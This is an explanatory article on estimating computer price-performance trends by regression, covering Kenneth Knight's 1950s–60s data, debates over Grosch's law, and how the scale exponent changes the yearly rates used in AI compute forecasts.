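# Measuring progress in computing hardware by regressing cost on performance, and what the trends imply for forecasts of AI compute

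## Why measuring computer progress takes a regression

Computers have become faster and cheaper almost without pause since they first went on sale in the early 1950s. The economist Triplett estimated in *Performance Measures for Computers* that by the early 2000s a unit of computing power cost about one hundred-thousandth of what it had fifty years before. To estimate the pace of this change, economists and engineers collect the prices and speeds of many machines and fit a regression, an equation that relates a machine's cost to its performance and its year. Statistical agencies use regressions to correct price indexes for improvements in computers, and people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use the estimated yearly rates of change to project how much computing a future budget will buy.

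The simple ratio of an old computer's price to a new one's is a poor measure of progress, because the two machines seldom differ only in age. The newer one may be far larger. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the launch price of Nvidia's fastest datacenter chips rose by 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025. Judged by price alone, hardware would appear to have got worse over a period in which computing became much cheaper. Machines also differ in purpose. Mainframes and microcomputers both contain processors, memory and disks, but they serve different markets, and storage and input/output equipment make up most of the cost of some systems, according to *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code.

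A machine's size can affect the cost of computing as much as many years of progress. In 1953 the computer scientist Herb Grosch put the cost of one multiplication on a desk calculator at about four cents (remarks in Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems*, 2025). A big electronic machine did a million multiplications in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent, making each one about a hundred times cheaper.

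AI chips available at the same time also vary widely in computing per dollar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivered about 18 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's H20 in the third quarter of 2025. Part of the gap arises because Google pays its manufacturing partners for chips it designed itself, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

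### Performance, cost and constant dollars

Performance is the amount of standard computing work a machine does per second. For AI chips, the usual measure is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The total work in a calculation is measured in FLOP. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the theoretical peak speed of each graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip used to train most AI models) because no benchmark test covers all the chips released since 2007. Real programs often run below this peak.

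Cost may be a purchase price or a rent, since customers rented many early computers by the month. Researchers also have to decide what the price includes. In one comparison, Epoch AI divided the price of a whole eight-GPU server by eight, so the price per GPU included a share of the surrounding equipment. Price-performance is performance divided by price, for example FLOP/s per dollar.

Price-performance takes account of both speed and price, and yet it does not isolate progress either. Suppose that a manufacturer sells a small and a large computer in year 0, and a new small and a new large one in year 4:

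| Machine | Year | Performance (million operations per second) | Price | Operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 1 | $10,000 | 100 |
| Large | 0 | 100 | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| Small | 4 | 4 | $5,000 | 800 |
| Large | 4 | 1,600 | $100,000 | 16,000 |

Price-performance rises eightfold between the two small machines and sixteenfold between the two large ones. Comparing the small machine of year 0 with the large machine of year 4 gives a 160-fold gain, while comparing the large machine of year 0 with the small machine of year 4 gives a loss of a fifth. The arithmetic is correct in every case, but each ratio mixes four years of progress with the discount that buyers of large machines get within any single year, and the mixture depends on which machines the researcher picked.

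Inflation adds a smaller distortion, because a dollar bought more overall in year 0 than in year 4. Researchers remove it by converting all prices into constant dollars, which have the purchasing power of one chosen date. Epoch AI divides a chip's release price by the value of a price index at release, then multiplies by the index's value at the chosen date. A chip that cost $10,000 when the index was 100 thus costs $12,500 in the dollars of a year when the index is 125.

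An index used to adjust prices for inflation is called a deflator, and choosing one is partly a matter of judgement. Our World in Data debated the choice at some length for *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) and settled on the US Consumer Price Index, because it shows what else the same money could have bought. An index of computer prices would cancel out the fall in cost that the researcher wants to measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave prices unadjusted and let readers apply the deflator they prefer. The choice matters little over a few years of low inflation. Epoch AI estimates that the computing bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 after adjusting for inflation, and by 45% a year without the adjustment.

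### The equation

Computer prices run from hundreds of dollars to many millions, and speeds cover a far wider range, so researchers work with logarithms. The natural logarithm, written ln, turns multiplication into addition: ln(xy) = ln(x) + ln(y). Doubling a price always adds 0.69 to its logarithm, whether the price goes from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. If a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so a graph of the logarithm against time is a straight line whose slope is that yearly rise.

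If cost follows a power law in performance, cost = k × performance^b, taking logarithms also gives a straight line, ln(cost) = ln(k) + b ln(performance). The slope b, called the scale exponent, is the percentage by which cost rises when performance rises by 1% among machines of the same year. A machine four times as fast costs twice as much if b is 0.5 and four times as much if b is 1, in which case larger machines offer no discount per unit of performance.

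Adding a term for the year completes the model:

**ln(cost) = a + b ln(performance) − g (year)**

Here a is the logarithm of the cost, in year 0, of a machine with one unit of performance. The coefficient g is the fixed-performance rate, the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost for a machine of given performance. The ratios in the table did not isolate this rate.

The four invented machines show how the equation finds it. In year 0 the large machine is 100 times as fast as the small one and costs 10 times as much. In year 4 it is 400 times as fast and costs 20 times as much. Both pairs give b = 0.5, since 10 is the square root of 100 and 20 the square root of 400. The slope then makes it possible to compare like with like. The small machine of year 4 has four times the performance of its predecessor, so at the predecessor's performance it would have cost half its actual price, $2,500. The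 predecessor cost $10,000. The same calculation for the large machines gives $25,000 against $100,000. At fixed performance, then, cost fell to a quarter in four years, and g = ln(4)/4, or 0.35. (The sixteenfold gain at an unchanged $100,000 is the same progress measured at a fixed budget, where the rate is g/b.)

A single pair of machines could not have given this answer, because two machines are not enough to determine both b and g in the equation. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300, which began to ship in 2025, with the P100 of 2016. In constant dollars, the newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. From these figures, the cost of a given performance fell by about 33% a year if b is 1, but by only about 10% a year if b is 0.5. Measuring progress as cost divided by performance assumes that b is 1, without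 evidence from other machines. Estimating b requires comparing large and small machines from the same year, which is why researchers need many machines and a regression.

Real machines scatter around the regression line because some are better value for their year than others, and because the recorded prices and speeds contain errors. The standard method, ordinary least squares, chooses a, b and g to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted ln(cost). Wider scatter makes these coefficients less certain. Simpler regressions that use only time as an explanatory variable are also uncertain. Epoch AI, for example, gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% around its figure of 49% a year.

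The term −g (year) also assumes that cost falls at a constant rate. Researchers can avoid this assumption by replacing the term with dummy variables, each equal to 1 for machines from one particular year and 0 for all others. The regression estimates a coefficient for each dummy, called the year effect, which shifts the line up or down for that year without changing its slope. One year has no dummy and serves as the base for the others. In the invented example, a single dummy for year 4 would have a coefficient of −1.39, which is −ln(4). Dividing its magnitude by four years gives the same rate as before, 0.35.

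Year dummies allow the pace of progress to vary from year to year, and it often does. In Epoch AI's data, the computing bought per dollar grew by about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The average of 49% does not show this change. The drawback of dummies is that each year's effect rests on that year's machines, and there may be only a handful.

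Economists arrived at the same kind of equation while trying to measure inflation. Triplett imagines an economy where the only computer in 1952 is a UNIVAC at $400,000 and the only one in 1955 is a better machine at $600,000. Part of the 50% increase pays for better performance, and an inflation figure should leave that part out. Dividing price by performance would remove too much or too little, because cost does not rise in proportion to computing power, and the value of extra speed to the user may not either. A regression of price on performance across many models estimates how much to remove. In Triplett's example, each additional UNIVAC's worth of performance adds 70% to the UNIVAC's price. If the new machine has 1.5 times the UNIVAC's performance, its price should be compared with $400,000 × 1.35, or $540,000, and computer prices have risen by 11%. If it has 1.8 times the performance,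 they have fallen by 4%.

A hedonic regression explains a product's price by its measurable characteristics. Triplett observes that Kenneth Knight estimated an equation of much the same form when he studied early computers in the 1960s to find their rate of technical progress.

### From growth rates to doubling times

Authors report their results in several units, which are easy to convert. If the logarithm of price-performance rises by r each year, then:

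- the yearly gain in price-performance is e^r − 1
- the yearly fall in the cost of a given amount of computing is 1 − e^(−r)
- the doubling time is ln(2)/r, or 0.693/r
- the tenfold time is ln(10)/r, or 2.303/r

If price-performance improves by 30% a year, it doubles in 0.693/0.262 = 2.6 years and grows tenfold in 2.303/0.262 = 8.8 years, where 0.262 is the natural logarithm of 1.3. Some forecasters use orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOMs) per year, which is one divided by the tenfold time in years.

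| Yearly gain | r | Yearly fall in cost | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.095 | 9% | 7.3 | 24.2 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.182 | 17% | 3.8 | 12.6 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0.262 | 23% | 2.6 | 8.8 | 0.11 |
| 41% | 0.347 | 29% | 2.0 | 6.6 | 0.15 |
| 49% | 0.399 | 33% | 1.7 | 5.8 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 50% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.30 |

The row for 41% corresponds to Moore's law in its common form, a doubling every two years. Growth in what a dollar buys is easy to confuse with the fall in price. The economist R. J. Gordon found that the quality-adjusted price of mainframes fell by a factor of 922 between 1951 and 1983, which Shape of Code converts to 23% a year over 33 years. That figure is the yearly growth in what a dollar bought, and it corresponds to a price fall of 19% a year.

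The rate of hardware improvement matters to AI forecasters because price-performance determines how much computing a given investment buys (*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023). According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, while training cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Growth of 49% a year in chip performance per dollar would roughly account for the difference (3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2), although Epoch AI measures that rate only from 2023. Most of the growth in compute has therefore come from spending. If spending levels off, forecasts will depend much more on the hardware rate, and modest differences in that rate compound. After ten years, a constant yearly budget buys about 14 times as much computing if the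 rate is 30% a year, and about 54 times as much if it is 49%.

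## Knight's regression of early computers, 1950 to 1962

The best-known regression on early computers appears in Kenneth Knight's *Changes in Computer Performance*, published in the magazine Datamation in September 1966. Knight, an assistant professor at Stanford's business school, collected data on 225 general-purpose computers introduced in the United States between 1944 and 1963 and estimated a performance score and a cost for each. He then fitted a line relating the two among machines of the same period. He called this line a technology curve and measured progress by how far it moved from one period to the next.

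### Scoring the machines

Knight did not time the computers on a common program. He worked out each machine's performance, P, in operations per second, from its design:

**P = 10¹² × M / (calculating time + idle time)**

Both times are in microseconds per million operations. Idle time is the time the processor spends waiting for data to enter or leave the machine, and M is a factor for memory size. If a computer with a memory factor of 1 calculates for 20 seconds and waits for 5 seconds per million operations, then P is 40,000.

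Some operations take much longer than others, so Knight needed to know how often real programs use each kind. For scientific work, he traced about 15 million operations from more than 100 problems on two IBM machines, the 704 and the 7090. Sharpe (1969) reports in *The Economics of Computers* that fixed-point additions and comparisons made up 10% of the total, floating-point additions 10%, multiplications 6% and divisions 2%. The other 72% were logic, branching and the movement of data. For commercial work, Knight traced about a million operations on an IBM 705, from nine programs for tasks such as payroll, billing and inventory control. The commercial set of weights, or instruction mix, gives floating-point additions and divisions zero weight and multiplications 1%.

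Knight estimated idle time from studies of eight models. Commercial programs handle more data, and for a machine with magnetic tape his formula assumes 100,000 words of input per million operations in commercial work and 20,000 in scientific work. Every computer therefore has a commercial score and a scientific score, which can rank machines very differently. The IBM 7090 scored 196 times as high as the tape version of the smaller IBM 1401 in scientific work, but only 28 times as high in commercial work.

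Knight had the most trouble with memory. He found no practical way to measure its influence, so he asked 43 engineers, programmers and other knowledgeable people for their opinions. Based on their answers, he made the score proportional to the square root of memory size for scientific work and to the cube root for commercial work. The memory factor is 1 for 32,000 words of 36 bits each, and a machine with a quarter as many words gets half the scientific score. The memory factor is the least reliable part of P, and it affects the slope of the curves because faster machines generally had larger memories.

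The cost measure, C, is the number of seconds of machine time that a dollar of rent buys. A higher C means a cheaper machine, and one at 10 seconds per dollar costs $360 an hour. A computer sold with eight memory sizes, three input-output systems, four channel arrangements and four sets of extras has 384 possible versions, so Knight priced one typical early configuration of each model. He dated it by its first delivery to a user. He acknowledged that pricing policies differed between manufacturers and that he could not always determine what equipment made up a system.

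### Fitting the technology curves

Plotted on logarithmic scales, the curves for different years appeared to have much the same shape, with later ones shifted towards higher performance. Knight therefore fitted a single equation with dummy variables for the dates. He grouped the machines into eight periods, merging the earlier years because they had few new models. The year 1962 served as the base, and the other seven periods had the dummies S₁ to S₇. Since the curves looked slightly bent, he also included the square of ln P:

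**ln C = a₀ + a₁ ln P + a₂ (ln P)² + β₁S₁ + … + β₇S₇**

After a first fit, Knight removed every machine that lay more than half a standard deviation below the curve for its period, meaning that a dollar bought unusually little time on it for a machine of its speed. He then fitted the equation again to the remaining machines, of which there were more than 120. The squared term turned out not to be significant, and leaving it out lowered the correlation coefficient only from 0.9596 to 0.9569, so he settled on straight lines. For scientific work the result was:

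**ln C = 8.9704 − 0.51934 ln P − year effect**

For commercial work the constant is 8.1672 and the slope is −0.459. The year effects are as follows, with the last column calculated from the scientific equation:

| Period | Year effect, scientific | Year effect, commercial | Seconds per dollar at 10,000 scientific operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| 1961 | 0.3650 | 0.3643 | 46 |
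| 1960 | 0.7874 | 0.6294 | 30 |
| 1959 | 1.0724 | 0.8561 | 23 |
| 1957–58 | 1.3028 | 0.9011 | 18 |
| 1955–56 | 1.6639 | 1.187 | 12.5 |
| 1953–54 | 1.9859 | 1.454 | 9 |
| 1950–52 | 2.5013 | 2.164 | 5 |

(Knight's standard error and t-value for the last commercial figure imply 2.146, so the article may have two digits the wrong way round.)

For a machine that performs 10,000 operations per second, whose logarithm is 9.2103, the equation gives 8.9704 − 0.51934 × 9.2103 = 4.187 for 1962. A dollar therefore bought e^4.187 seconds, or about 66. For 1955–56, the year effect lowers the logarithm by 1.6639 to 2.523, so a dollar bought about 12.5 seconds. Two machines in Knight's list come close to these values. The IBM 704 of 1956, at 10,670 operations per second, gave 13.2 seconds per dollar, and the SDS 920 of 1962, at 9,244, gave 65.6. Their rents were roughly $273 and $55 an hour. The figure for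 1950–52 is an extrapolation, since no computer of those years reached 700 operations per second.

C is the reciprocal of cost, so the signs are the reverse of those in the general equation and the scale exponent b is 0.519. A machine with four times the performance cost about twice as much, which is close to Grosch's law.

The slope in Knight's regression has a standard error of only 0.017, while the standard errors of the scientific year effects are between 0.16 and 0.20. The improvement over the whole period is beyond doubt, but the improvement between 1961 and 1962, estimated at 0.365 with a standard error of 0.17, is not well determined.

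### The yearly rates

Knight estimated that the curves shifted by an average improvement of 81% a year for scientific computation and 87% for commercial computation from 1950 to 1962. Sharpe explains that these figures measure growth in the performance available for a fixed sum. The cost of a given performance fell much more slowly.

The article does not show how Knight calculated the averages, and they do not follow from his coefficients by compounding. The scientific coefficients imply growth of about 55% a year between 1951, the middle of the first period, and 1962. The 81% can be reproduced by squaring the cost ratio for each of the seven steps between periods to get a gain in performance, halving the percentage gain where the later period covers two years, and taking the simple average of the seven results. This method also gives 90% for 1953–54, the value that Sharpe took from Knight's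 chart. However, it gives at most 77% on the commercial coefficients, so the match may be a coincidence. If Knight used this method, his figure is too high as a growth rate, because performance that rises by 180% in two years grows by 67% a year, not 90%. The compound rate of 55% is the safer summary of his scientific equation.

Improvement was faster up to 1954 and from 1960 onwards than in the years between, although Sharpe notes that only two of the yearly changes differed significantly from the average. Knight attributed the large gain in commercial computing in 1953–54 to the spread of magnetic tape units, which matter most to programs that read and write a lot of data. He had no simple explanation for the other variations.

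In *Technological Change and Learning in the Computer Industry* (1968), Knight and James Barr tried to explain progress by its causes rather than by calendar year. Sharpe describes an early version that covered 223 machines. An equation with cost and a constant yearly trend explained 56% of the variation in scientific performance. Replacing the trend with the number of models the industry had already introduced raised the share to 77%, and replacing it with a set of six innovations, including transistors and magnetic-core memory, did about as well. In an equation that combined the explanations, the only innovation with a significant effect was the index register, a part of the processor that helps programs step through lists of data. Sharpe was reluctant to conclude that transistors had mattered so little, because many of these variables rose together, and in such a regression the effect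 of one variable can be wrongly attributed to another that is unimportant.

### The average machine or the frontier

An ordinary regression line runs through the middle of the data and describes the average machine. Knight wanted his curves to show the limits of performance, so he removed machines from only one side of the curve. If the machines are normally distributed around the curve, his rule removes 31% of them, and the rest lie on average half a standard deviation above the original curve. He seems to have removed more, roughly 40%, since about 210 of his machines date from 1950 to 1962 and his final sample contained a little over 120.

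The new curve describes the average of the better machines, which is not quite a frontier, because least squares still draws it through the middle of the machines that remain. The rule also treats errors in rent unevenly, since a computer was likely to drop out if Knight overestimated its rent, but stayed in and helped raise the curve if he underestimated it.

Trimming doesn't change the estimated rate of progress if machines scatter equally widely in every period, because all the curves rise by the same amount. But if value for money varied more among early machines, many of which were one-off laboratory projects, trimming raises the early curves more than the later ones, and the regression understates how fast the average machine improved. Trimming also makes the fit look better than it is, because removing outliers reduces the scatter used to calculate standard errors and correlations.

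A more serious problem concerns the largest machines. Knight warned that the straight lines could not continue indefinitely, because extra performance becomes very expensive near the limits of what engineers can build, and he drew the bends on his charts by hand. His examples were the computers of the SAGE air-defense system, the Univac LARC and the IBM Stretch. Stretch, delivered in 1961, gave 2.1 seconds per dollar, while the scientific curve for its year gives 7.0. Machines like these are the main evidence that the curve bends, but they are also the ones his rule was most likely to remove before he tested the squared term. The test is therefore weak evidence that the relation is straight for the largest machines.

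Sharpe called the trimming "relatively arbitrary" but accepted its purpose of removing overpriced systems and measurement errors. Musgrave (1973), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Centers*, was more critical. He noted that Knight had not presented results for the full sample, and remarked that deleting observations that do not fit is more common in engineering than in other fields. An economist would ask what else made those machines expensive and add it to the equation. Knight in effect assumed that, once the overpriced systems were removed, only performance and measurement error affected cost within a period. The missing results are the more serious problem, because without them readers cannot tell how much the slope and the year effects depend on the trimming rule.

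### The machines of 1963 to 1967

Knight continued the series in Datamation in January 1968 with *Evolving Computer Performance 1963–1967*, which scored another 93 computers by the same formula. Its regressions cover 111 machines introduced from 1962 to 1966, with 1962 again as the base year. Later years now carry a plus sign, because a dollar bought more time:

- **Scientific:** ln C = 6.823 − 0.322 ln P, plus 0.272 for 1963, 0.415 for 1964, 0.822 for 1965 and 0.988 for 1966
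- **Commercial:** ln C = 7.441 − 0.404 ln P, plus 0.385, 0.723, 1.186 and 1.550 for the same years

Knight reported that the performance available at a fixed cost had grown by about 115% a year for scientific work and 160% for commercial work. Unlike the earlier averages, these figures match the compound rates that the coefficients imply. He concluded that progress had continued and "possibly slightly accelerated".

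For scientific work, most of the apparent acceleration comes from a flatter slope, which turns the same fall in cost into a much larger gain in performance. At a given performance, the logarithm of seconds per dollar rose by about 0.23 a year from 1951 to 1962 and only slightly faster, by about 0.25 a year, from 1962 to 1966. For commercial work, this yearly rise increased from about 0.20 to 0.39.

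The CDC 6600 of 1964 shows how quickly the most powerful computers improved. It did 19 times as much scientific work per second as Stretch for about a quarter of the rent. At 8.3 seconds per dollar, it lay almost exactly on the curve for its year.

The new regressions also differ from the old ones in method. Knight states in a footnote that he used all the general-purpose computers of the period, whereas the earlier article had eliminated technologically inferior systems. (Sharpe says that Knight trimmed the data in both studies, but Knight's own account is the better evidence.) The two articles give different curves for 1962. For a machine doing 1,000 scientific operations per second, the trimmed curve gives 218 seconds per dollar and the untrimmed one 99. At 100,000 operations per second, the figures are 20 and 23. The trimmed curve is steeper, not simply the untrimmed curve shifted upward,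 either because the trimming mainly removed slow machines with high rents or because the 1950s really did differ from the 1960s.

### Refitting Knight's data

Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, refitted both sets of data in *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), working from scanned copies of the articles. He gives the slope as 1/b, the power of cost to which performance is proportional. For the later machines he obtained 2.85 and 2.94, roughly in line with Knight's 2.5 and 3.1. For the earlier commercial data he obtained 2.38, against Knight's 2.18. The earlier scientific data gave 3.56, against Knight's 1.92, and no change to the model would bring the figure down. Jones concluded that either he or Knight had made a big mistake, unless Knight had used values very different from those he published.

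There may be no mistake, because Jones does not mention that Knight left out some machines, and he appears to have included them in his fit. Converted into scale exponents, his results for the earlier data are about 0.28 for scientific work and 0.42 for commercial work. These are close to the 0.32 and 0.40 that Knight found for 1962–66, when he also kept every machine. If so, the relation between cost and performance hardly changed between the two periods, and the 0.519 in the 1966 article is largely a result of leaving out machines. This explanation is not certain, because Jones also used a slightly different model and somewhat different years.

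Jones found that, at any given performance, the seconds of computing a dollar bought rose by 15% a year between 1953 and 1961, for both commercial and scientific work. Knight's coefficients for about the same years imply 16% for commercial work but 24% for scientific work. The refit therefore closely reproduces Knight's commercial results, but the scientific rate, like the scientific slope, depends on how the analyst treats the sample.

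Knight's equation also assumes that the slope was the same in every period, and Sharpe observed that the method offers no way to check this. According to Shape of Code, when Jones fitted each year separately, the slopes were not close to the one given by Grosch's law. Some of that variation is bound to be noise, because there are so few machines in a single year.

Jones has put his code and data online, so others can apply the trimming rule and check whether it explains the difference. Knight's two articles supply 310 rows of data, and his 1985 paper adds 120 more from the late 1960s and the 1970s, according to Jones's *relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023).

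## What the slope means, and how one regression yields several yearly rates

Knight's scientific equation implies that computing improved by about 25% or about 55% a year, depending on what stays constant in the comparison. Both figures come from the same coefficients, and they differ because of the slope b. What a published rate means therefore depends on which comparison its author made, and its reliability often depends on how well the data determine b.

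### Three rates from one equation

In the basic model, ln(cost) = a + b ln(performance) − g (year), the fixed-performance rate is g. This rate suits a buyer who needs a machine of a certain speed and has no use for a faster one.

Another buyer spends the same sum every year, so ln(cost) stays constant. Then b times the yearly rise in ln(performance) must equal g, which makes that rise g/b. This fixed-budget rate is the higher of the two when b is below 1, because the buyer gains from a year of progress and also moves along the line to a bigger machine, which costs less per operation. If b is 0.5 and the cost of a given performance halves, the same budget buys four times the performance.

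Many published trends measure neither of these, because the researcher fits a line to price-performance against time. Substituting the basic model into ln(performance) − ln(cost) gives:

**ln(price-performance) = −a + (1 − b) ln(performance) + g (year)**

If the logarithm of the typical machine's performance rises by m a year, price-performance rises by **g + (1 − b)m**, which is the ratio trend. The first term is progress, and the second is the discount for size, which accumulates as machines get bigger.

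The other two rates are special cases of the ratio trend. If the typical machine never gets faster, m is zero and the ratio trend equals g. If it gets faster at the rate that keeps its price constant, m and the ratio trend both equal g/b. When b is below 1 and the typical machine becomes more expensive, the ratio trend exceeds both of the other rates. All three rates are equal for every value of m only if b = 1.

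The invented machines in the earlier example had b = 0.5 and g = 0.35. The small model became four times as fast in four years, so m was also 0.35, and the formula gives 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.52 a year, or a factor of eight in four years. For the misleading comparison between the old small machine and the new large one, m is 1.84 and the formula gives 1.27 a year, which matches the 160-fold gain.

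Sharpe's book opens with the same two comparisons, observing that the best machine is the most effective one at a given cost, or the cheapest one at a given effectiveness. He also warns against fixing a requirement before looking at prices, since the right amount of computing depends on what a little more of it would cost. When prices fall, buyers change both how much they spend and what size of machine they choose, and m partly reflects those choices. A ratio trend can therefore speed up because buyers move to larger machines, even if g doesn't change.

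The fixed-budget rate also assumes that the whole budget is spent on one machine. A buyer of many identical machines gets the performance of one multiplied by the number bought, at the same price-performance as a single machine. If b is below 1, this buyer does best with the largest model on sale, and the yearly gain then depends on how fast the performance of the largest model grows.

### Knight's equation at fixed performance and at fixed budget

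Over the 11 years from 1951 to 1962, Knight's scientific year effects give g = 2.5013/11, or 0.227. At fixed performance, the computing time that a dollar bought rose by about 25% a year, equivalent to a 20% yearly fall in cost. Dividing g by the slope of 0.519 gives 0.438, which means that the performance available for a fixed rent grew at a compound rate of 55% a year. For the commercial equation, the two growth rates are about 22% and 53%.

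A ratio trend also needs a value for m. The geometric mean of scientific performance (the number whose logarithm is the average of the logarithms) was about 36 operations per second for the machines Knight dated to 1950–52 and about 2,400 for those he dated to 1962. That makes m about 0.38, and the formula gives 0.227 + 0.481 × 0.38 = 0.41 a year.

| Measure | Yearly rise in logarithm | Yearly growth | Growth over 11 years |
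|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed performance, g | 0.227 | 25% | 12-fold |
| Ratio trend, g + (1 − b)m | 0.41 | 51% | 91-fold |
| Fixed budget, g/b | 0.438 | 55% | 124-fold |
| Knight's published average | 0.593 | 81% | 683-fold |

Dividing performance by rent for every machine in the list gives a lower trend in the ratio, about 43% a year. Knight fitted his equation only to the better-value machines, and the average machine of 1962 was further below his curve than the average machine of 1950–52.

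None of the three rates is close to 81%. For the ratio trend to reach 81%, the typical machine's performance would have had to grow by 114% a year, but it grew by about 46%. A forecaster who compounds the published average over the whole period will overstate the gain at a fixed budget more than fivefold.

### Why machines of different sizes must be on sale together

The data can separate b from g only if large and small machines appear in the same year. In 1962, for example, Knight's list runs from the Univac 1004, at fewer than 2 scientific operations per second and about $7.50 an hour, to the IBM 7094, at 175,900 operations per second and about $410 an hour. The IBM machine was about 98,000 times as fast for 55 times the rent. Because both machines are from the same year, the difference in rent reflects their size and peculiarities rather than progress.

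Now suppose that the sample contains one flagship machine a year, and that its performance grows by exactly 50% a year while its price grows by 10%. In logarithms, m is 0.405 and the price rises by 0.095. The model requires only that bm − g equals 0.095, and infinitely many pairs of b and g meet that condition:

| Assumed b | Yearly fall in cost at fixed performance | Yearly rise in performance at fixed budget | Ratio trend |
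|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.75 | 19% | 32% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 24% | 36% |
| 0.235 | 0% | 0% | 36% |

Every row fits the prices perfectly. In the last row, there was no progress, and customers paid for bigger machines along an unchanging line. The ratio trend is the same in every row because calculating it doesn't require a value for b, which is one reason it is popular. But it doesn't answer either buyer's question unless b is 1 or the typical machine follows one of the special cases.

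The performance of real flagships does not grow at a perfectly steady rate, so the regression will usually return an estimate of b. That estimate depends on the years in which performance jumped by more or less than usual, and on whether the price jumped too. A single generation with an unusual price can therefore change it a lot. The standard error of b is proportional to 1/√(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in ln(performance) that the year explains. Compared with a sample that has the same spread of performance but no link between performance and year, the standard error is about three times as large if the year explains 90% of the variation, and ten times as large if it explains 99%.

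Year dummies make the requirement stricter. They absorb all differences between yearly averages, so b depends entirely on comparisons between machines from the same year. With only one machine a year, b can't be estimated. Knight had about 20 machines from 1950–52 and another 20 from 1962, spread over a huge range of speeds. Few later researchers have had such favorable data.

### The case for and against Grosch's law

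For many years, the debate about b centered on one value, 0.5. In 1953 Herb Grosch proposed that doing a calculation ten times as cheaply requires a machine a hundred times as fast. Such a machine does a hundred times as many calculations per second at a tenth of the cost each, so running it for a second costs ten times as much. Cost therefore rises as the square root of performance, which makes b 0.5. People usually state Grosch's law the other way round, saying that computing power rises as the square of cost.

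Grosch had little evidence for his law. In a letter that Computerwoche printed as *Grosch's Law Revisited*, he recalled drawing the line on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950, before mass-produced computers existed. His points included logarithm tables, desk calculators, punched-card equipment and the ENIAC, and he described the costs of the one-off machines as the wildest guesswork. A line through such different technologies is weak evidence of what a larger model of the same kind of computer should cost.

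Knight supplied the first substantial test of Grosch's law. His slopes of 0.519 and 0.459 lie on either side of one half, and he concluded that the law held. He rejected Charles Adams's 1962 proposal that power rises only as the square root of cost, which would make b equal to 2. Yet Knight also suspected that the agreement might come from manufacturers' pricing. The law was popular and computers were hard to price, so companies could have used it to set their rents. Grosch later wrote that the line had fitted for decades partly because companies used it for pricing, which made it a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

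Rents alone cannot show whether larger computers are discounted because they are cheaper to produce or because the seller follows a pricing rule. Musgrave describes a 1966 study in which Solomon compared five models of IBM's System/360, assuming that they differed only in size. This removes most differences in technology and date, but IBM set all five prices, so any discount on the larger models could have either cause. The cause need not concern a customer choosing a machine, but it matters to a forecaster because a pricing rule can disappear as soon as a competitor undercuts it.

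Economies of scale also mattered to regulators. In 1966 the US Federal Communications Commission began an inquiry into the computer and communications industries, asking among other things whether computing should become a regulated public utility, like electricity. If one large shared machine is much cheaper than many small ones, computing tends towards natural monopoly. Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, argued that large installations had an even greater cost advantage when operating expenses were added to hardware costs. Most installed computers were nevertheless small, so he examined nearly 10,000 machines in manufacturing firms to see whether users behaved as if size brought significant savings. He concluded that they did, and that even the largest machines then on sale might be smaller than the most efficient size. But firms were responding to the rental prices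 they were offered, so their behavior is evidence of a discount on larger machines but doesn't show what caused it.

In 1979 Cale, Gremillion and McKenney fitted econometric models to the US market and concluded that single measures such as Grosch's law were too simple to be meaningful. They predicted price from several hardware characteristics and found that the market for large general-purpose systems was stable and predictable, while the market for small business computers was unstable. A later reply, *Comments on price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems*, identified several errors in the way they set up their models and offered an alternative that separated the effects of technological advance and computer size, which g and b are meant to capture.

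In *Grosch's law re-revisited*, Ein-Dor (1985) divided computers into groups by size and power, and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. In a hypothetical case, two small computers have 1 and 4 units of performance and cost $20,000 and $40,000, while two mainframes have 16 and 64 units and cost $800,000 and $1.6 million. Within each pair, b is 0.5, so the larger model costs less per unit of performance. A single line through all four machines has a slope of about 1.16, because the mainframes cost more per unit than the small computers.

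Two years later, Mendelson (1987) rejected the law outright in *Economies of scale in computing*. He concluded that computing had constant returns to scale, meaning that b is 1, and that this should affect whether organizations centralize their computing. *Computer hardware performance* (1989) reached the same result for mainframes and superminis (the largest minicomputers) of 1981–85. It analyzed production and cost functions and used both lease and purchase prices, so the finding does not depend on whether machines were leased or bought.

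Grosch argued that a bare minicomputer might calculate very fast for $5,000 but would run out of numbers to process in under a second. Once the owner had added disks, memory, printers and software, he said, the cost of useful work would be back on his line. The objection has some force. If the recorded price of a small computer leaves out equipment that the price of a large one includes, small machines look too cheap and the estimate of b is too high. But this does not show that b was 0.5, and Grosch gave no figures for complete systems.

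Computing still has some economies of scale. Anderson, Grimaila and Richmond (2005), in *Enterprise computing*, estimated how server prices rise with performance and reported both economies and diseconomies of scale. They noted that support for Grosch's law had come largely from tests of processors doing sequences of mathematical calculations, which are only part of what a business server does.

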